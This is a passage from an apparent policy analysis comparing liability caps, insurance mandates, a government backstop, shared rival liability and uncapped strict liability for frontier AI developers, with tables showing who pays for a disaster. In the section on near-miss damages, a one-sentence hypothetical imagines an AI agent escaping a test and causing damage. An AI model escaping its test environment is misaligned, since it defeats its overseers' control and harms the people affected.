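A company can't pay victims out of its valuation, but Anthropic also has roughly $237 billion in cash and investments, so even a $200 billion cap would fail Trout's condition today. A $15 billion cap would fall short by more than $220 billion, though it would satisfy the condition for a start-up with $2 billion.

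Congress could set the cap higher, but Anthropic's assets may be much larger or smaller in two years because it is earning and spending quickly. A cap set as a multiple of each developer's assets would adjust to such changes. However, any cap that satisfies Trout's condition is worth nothing to shareholders.

The only purpose left for such a cap is to limit how much insurance a developer must buy, and a statute can do that directly. Nearly every American state requires drivers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance, but the minimum does not limit what a driver owes for a crash. Congress could likewise require $20 billion of cover without capping the developer's liability.

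The $200 billion figure is a guess. In the example above, it would be right if only the first two safety measures existed, but wrong if the third did too, because a developer would buy the third only if it could lose more than $500 billion. Nobody knows how many such measures exist for frontier AI, and the number may change as safety research improves.

### Trout's 2025 mandate

By December 2025 Trout no longer thought that judgment-proofness was the main problem at the large labs. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. If he is right, they give little thought to damages, so a cap might not make them much more careless.

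Trout now puts more weight on the race for market share. Competition encourages work that makes a chatbot more reliable, because reliability helps to sell it. But it gives labs less reason to fund research into rare disasters, which costs a lot up front and produces results that rivals can copy. An accident at one lab could also damage the reputation of all the others, and no single lab has enough reason to prevent that. The founders' overconfidence makes these problems worse.

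So his later article recommends a more specific mandate. A few frontier developers would have to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and the policy could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high financial rating and could not be the developer's captive, because a captive would share its owner's optimism.

Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate for about $100 million of cover that lets insurers write their own exclusions. The largest companies would then insure themselves, insurers would exclude catastrophes from everyone else's policies, and very little would change.

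Insurers said they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit a year, but that the market would probably fail above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic could easily pay that out of its revenue, but finding an insurer to sell the policy would be harder.

Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Mutuals have the best record of reducing losses, because members benefit from each other's safety and can put pressure on careless members. If the developers refused, the government could threaten to make insurance companies form a pool to cover them, and the pool would probably charge more.

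The liability cap matters much less in this version. Trout mostly leaves existing liability law in place and mentions a limit only as a way to lower premiums "at the potential cost of moral hazard." He thinks the hazard would be small if the limit were high enough. His mandate could therefore work without a cap.

A mutual insurer formed by AI developers would need to examine each member's most valuable secrets with the help of engineers on loan from competitors. The members might also agree on lenient standards, since strict ones would slow them all down.

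Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), would gain from rules that make developers buy cover, but Trout has said he finished the research before joining. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded the research. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's Rune Kvist predicted a $500 billion market for insuring AI agents by 2030.

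### Whether insurers make companies safer

Compulsory insurance improves safety only if insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one, and charge the careless one more or refuse to cover it. The best evidence that they can do this comes from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly, and can add a surcharge to a plant's premium based on what it finds. According to Trout's 2025 article, the insurer's ratings of plants correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with the industry's private safety index.

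That doesn't prove that insurance premiums made any plant safer. Premiums are so low that even doubling one would barely matter to a company selling hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity. And the government could close a dangerous plant, which is a much stronger threat than a higher premium.

Pressure from other utilities may have mattered more. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body, also inspects plants, and utilities have to join it to get cover from the mutual insurer they own. According to Trout, the Institute once got a utility's two top executives fired by showing the board and the regulator warnings that the executives had ignored.

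The evidence from cyber insurance is much less encouraging. By Trout's account, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff used the record of cyber insurers to show how hard it would be to price one AI company's risk relative to another's. Insurers tend to base premiums on easily checked traits such as a company's size and industry, so a company that improves its security may pay about the same as one that doesn't. CSIS agrees that cyber insurers learned to price risk without developing a way to check their customers' security and discipline them. It adds that Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form, instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data.

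Cyber insurance was still profitable. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of the premiums they collected. An insurer can evidently profit without making its customers safer, by estimating average losses well, setting low coverage limits and excluding the worst cases.

Trout replies that a government agency would also struggle to judge AI risks, because nearly all the expertise is inside the companies. He adds that insurers can refuse to cover companies that skip a basic precaution, as cyber insurers do when they require a second login step. He also argues that even crude premiums that rise with a developer's size would restrain activity, which he thinks the AI race has pushed too high.

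Market structure may explain why nuclear insurers tried harder than cyber insurers to make their customers safer. If a cyber insurer pays to make a customer safer, a competitor can win that customer with a lower price and benefit from the improvements. American Nuclear Insurers has no such competitor. But a monopoly works well only under strict liability. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so a monopoly insurer can limit its payouts by keeping the whole industry's standards low.

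Like nuclear power, frontier AI has a few large companies that one insurer could inspect. But AI models change much faster than reactors, so a report on a developer's model in January may be of little use in judging the one it releases in June. AI insurers will therefore probably not do as well as the nuclear ones.

Insurers also have much less influence over criminals than over accidents, because they can require a developer to block dangerous requests but can't inspect the person trying to make a pathogen.

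### A layered backstop

None of these insurance schemes comes close to covering $1 trillion, so some proposals add the government. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), a coalition organized by AIUC, make the most detailed case for this in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They think private insurers could strain to cover disasters in the low tens of billions of dollars. Above that, they suggest combining insurers, an industry mutual, investors who buy catastrophe bonds, and finally the government.

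CSIS recommends a similar structure and says the coalition puts the first private layer at about $500 million and the industry pool in the low tens of billions. These figures are less firm than they look, because Trout and colleagues call the proportions in their diagram illustrative, and the $500 million and $13 billion they give when discussing backstops are the sizes of the layers in nuclear insurance.

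Both groups also say the federal government backs the nuclear industry's layers of cover. But the federal indemnity for large reactors ended in 1982, so a firm federal promise to pay for AI losses would be closer to the original Price-Anderson Act than to the present one.

The coalition's main worry is that insurers could suddenly withdraw from AI after a disaster. Businesses might then stop using it, and $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy trillions. When insurers cut back terrorism cover after September 11, 2001, airlines stopped flying and construction projects halted. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. A government backstop agreed in advance might prevent a similar panic, and the government could set safety requirements and charge premiums in return.

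CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop but wait for better data before activating it. It says the law should define what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be, and who decides, because otherwise insurers would fight over the definitions for years. If the risk turns out to be insurable, it says, the backstop "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing." But like the nuclear cap, a free backstop would be a subsidy even if it never paid out, and the riskiest developers would gain the most from it.

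According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a government backstop like the one for terrorism insurance would have the greatest capacity to cover extreme losses but has the weakest near-term prospects, because no large AI disaster has yet created political pressure for it.

These two groups are connected through Fathom, which paid for the CSIS paper and has a staff member among the coalition's 37 authors. Other authors work for Aon, QBE, Generali, OpenAI and Anthropic. Only Trout endorses everything in the coalition's work. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry think the coalition's warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell insurance.

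### Making rivals share the bill

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay for a catastrophe, all the other frontier developers, rather than taxpayers, should have to cover the rest. He borrowed the idea from the state associations that pay the customers of insurers that fail.

The scheme would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. If OpenAI might have to pay for Anthropic's accident, it would want Anthropic to test its models properly, and it might share safety tools it would otherwise keep to itself. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that companies could make safety agreements without breaking competition law.

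Friedman would have rivals pay nothing until the responsible company had run out of money. That company would still lose everything it has, which is his main answer to the objection that a company will take less care if its rivals pay. He allows for exceptions, since it might be worth saving a lab close to an important safety discovery, and the rivals' money could then be a loan.

This goes much further than the nuclear version. Another plant's accident can cost a reactor owner at most about $166 million per reactor, while an AI developer could lose everything because of a competitor. There are only a handful of developers, compared with 95 reactors, so each share would also be very large. And if a disaster destroyed the demand for AI, every developer would lose value at the moment it had to pay.

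Friedman would set each company's share by its riskiness, using factors such as computing power, model size and revenue. These mostly measure a developer's size rather than how careful it is. A large developer with excellent safety practices might owe more than a small reckless one, so the formula would discourage growth more than carelessness.

He also points out that the plan depends on the underlying liability law. If courts usually find the developer not liable, the other developers have no liability to share.

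### Liability without a cap

Gabriel Weil, a critic of the Illinois shield, would make developers strictly liable without a cap. He is one of the coalition's authors, and it lists him at the Institute for Law & AI and the University of Houston. Under his approach, a developer that has the $300 billion could lose all of it, but the approach has to deal with damage that no developer can pay for.

He proposes charging developers for near misses, while they can still pay. According to Trout and colleagues, he would expand punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to cover the loss that a near miss could have been expected to cause.

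Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and causes $100 million of damage, and experts think the same escape had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average loss from that risk is $1 billion, so the court would add that amount to the damages the developer owes. A developer with $2 billion could pay this, but not the cost of a trillion-dollar disaster. The prospect of such awards would make even a small developer take into account the full damage it might cause.

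But the court has to know the probability. If the true chance was 1 in 10,000, the right award is $100 million, and experts for each side would surely disagree by more than that. Heavy penalties for near misses would also encourage companies to hide them. Trout and colleagues say that companies facing cyber lawsuits sometimes conceal what investigators find, because it could prove negligence. Weil's plan would therefore need strict reporting rules.

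Weil also wants compulsory cover to pay only after the company has used up its own assets. The owners would then have as much to lose as they would without insurance, whereas an ordinary policy pays first and protects them.

Uncapped strict liability might lead developers to build and sell less. People who expect large public benefits from AI would see that as a loss, but those who think the AI race has gone too far would welcome it.

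### Who would pay for a disaster

The tables below compare these plans for a developer with $300 billion in collectible assets and one with $2 billion. They assume that:

- Courts hold the developer liable for all the damage under every rule. If the developer won under present law, the victims would bear the whole loss.
- Trout's 2024 plan has a $200 billion cap and $20 billion of compulsory insurance. The amount of insurance is an assumption, because the paper doesn't give one.
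- Trout's 2025 plan has $2 billion of cover from a mutual and no cap.
- The backstop has a $0.5 billion insured layer, a $20 billion industry pool that everyone can afford to fund, and unlimited federal money above that. The developer owes nothing more.
- Under Friedman's plan, the other developers can together pay $500 billion.
- Under Weil's plan, $20 billion of insurance pays once the developer has run out of money.

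All amounts are in billions of dollars. This is the developer with $300 billion:

| Rule | $100 billion of damage | $1 trillion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | Developer 100 | Developer 300, victims 700 |
| $15 billion cap alone | Developer 15, victims 85 | Developer 15, victims 985 |
| Trout, 2024 | Insurers 20, developer 80 | Insurers 20, developer 180, victims 800 |
| Trout, 2025 | Mutual 2, developer 98 | Mutual 2, developer 300, victims 698 |
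| Layered backstop | Insurers 0.5, pool 20, government 79.5 | Insurers 0.5, pool 20, government 979.5 |
| Friedman | Developer 100 | Developer 300, other developers 500, victims 200 |
| Weil | Developer 100 | Developer 300, insurers 20, victims 680 |

And this is the developer with $2 billion:

| Rule | $100 billion of damage | $1 trillion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | Developer 2, victims 98 | Developer 2, victims 998 |
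| $15 billion cap alone | Developer 2, victims 98 | Developer 2, victims 998 |
| Trout, 2024 | Insurers 20, developer 2, victims 78 | Insurers 20, developer 2, victims 978 |
| Trout, 2025 | Mutual 2, developer 2, victims 96 | Mutual 2, developer 2, victims 996 |
| Layered backstop | Insurers 0.5, pool 20, government 79.5 | Insurers 0.5, pool 20, government 979.5 |
| Friedman | Developer 2, other developers 98 | Developer 2, other developers 500, victims 498 |
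| Weil | Developer 2, insurers 20, victims 78 | Developer 2, insurers 20, victims 978 |

In a trillion-dollar disaster, the rich developer's victims would collect less under Trout's 2024 plan than under present law, because the $200 billion cap is below what the company could pay. They would collect more only if the cap were above $300 billion. The small developer's victims would collect more under the plan at either size of loss, although they would still bear most of the damage.

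Under Friedman's plan, a trillion-dollar disaster would use up everything the other developers could pay and still not fully compensate victims. If those developers collapsed too, the country could lose its AI companies because of one firm's mistake. The plan works much better for a $100 billion disaster at a small developer, because the others could pay the remaining $98 billion and survive.

The backstop is the only plan that pays every victim in full, but it costs taxpayers up to $979.5 billion and lets the rich developer keep nearly all of its $300 billion. If five developers shared the $20 billion pool equally, a disaster would cost the responsible company $4 billion in damages, so the company would not buy even the first safety measure in the earlier example. Requiring the developer to spend all its own assets before the government paid anything would restore the incentive it has today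 and save taxpayers nearly $300 billion.

The government could also charge for the backstop. If the premium matched the average loss, the developer would pay about $980 million a year for the government's layer, and halving the risk would save it $490 million. It would then buy all three safety measures, because the premium would make it take into account almost the whole trillion dollars of damage. A flat premium would not give it this incentive. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, and Trout expects such funds to do nothing for safety. To avoid the same result with AI, the government would have to estimate each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe and update the estimate whenever the developer released a new model.
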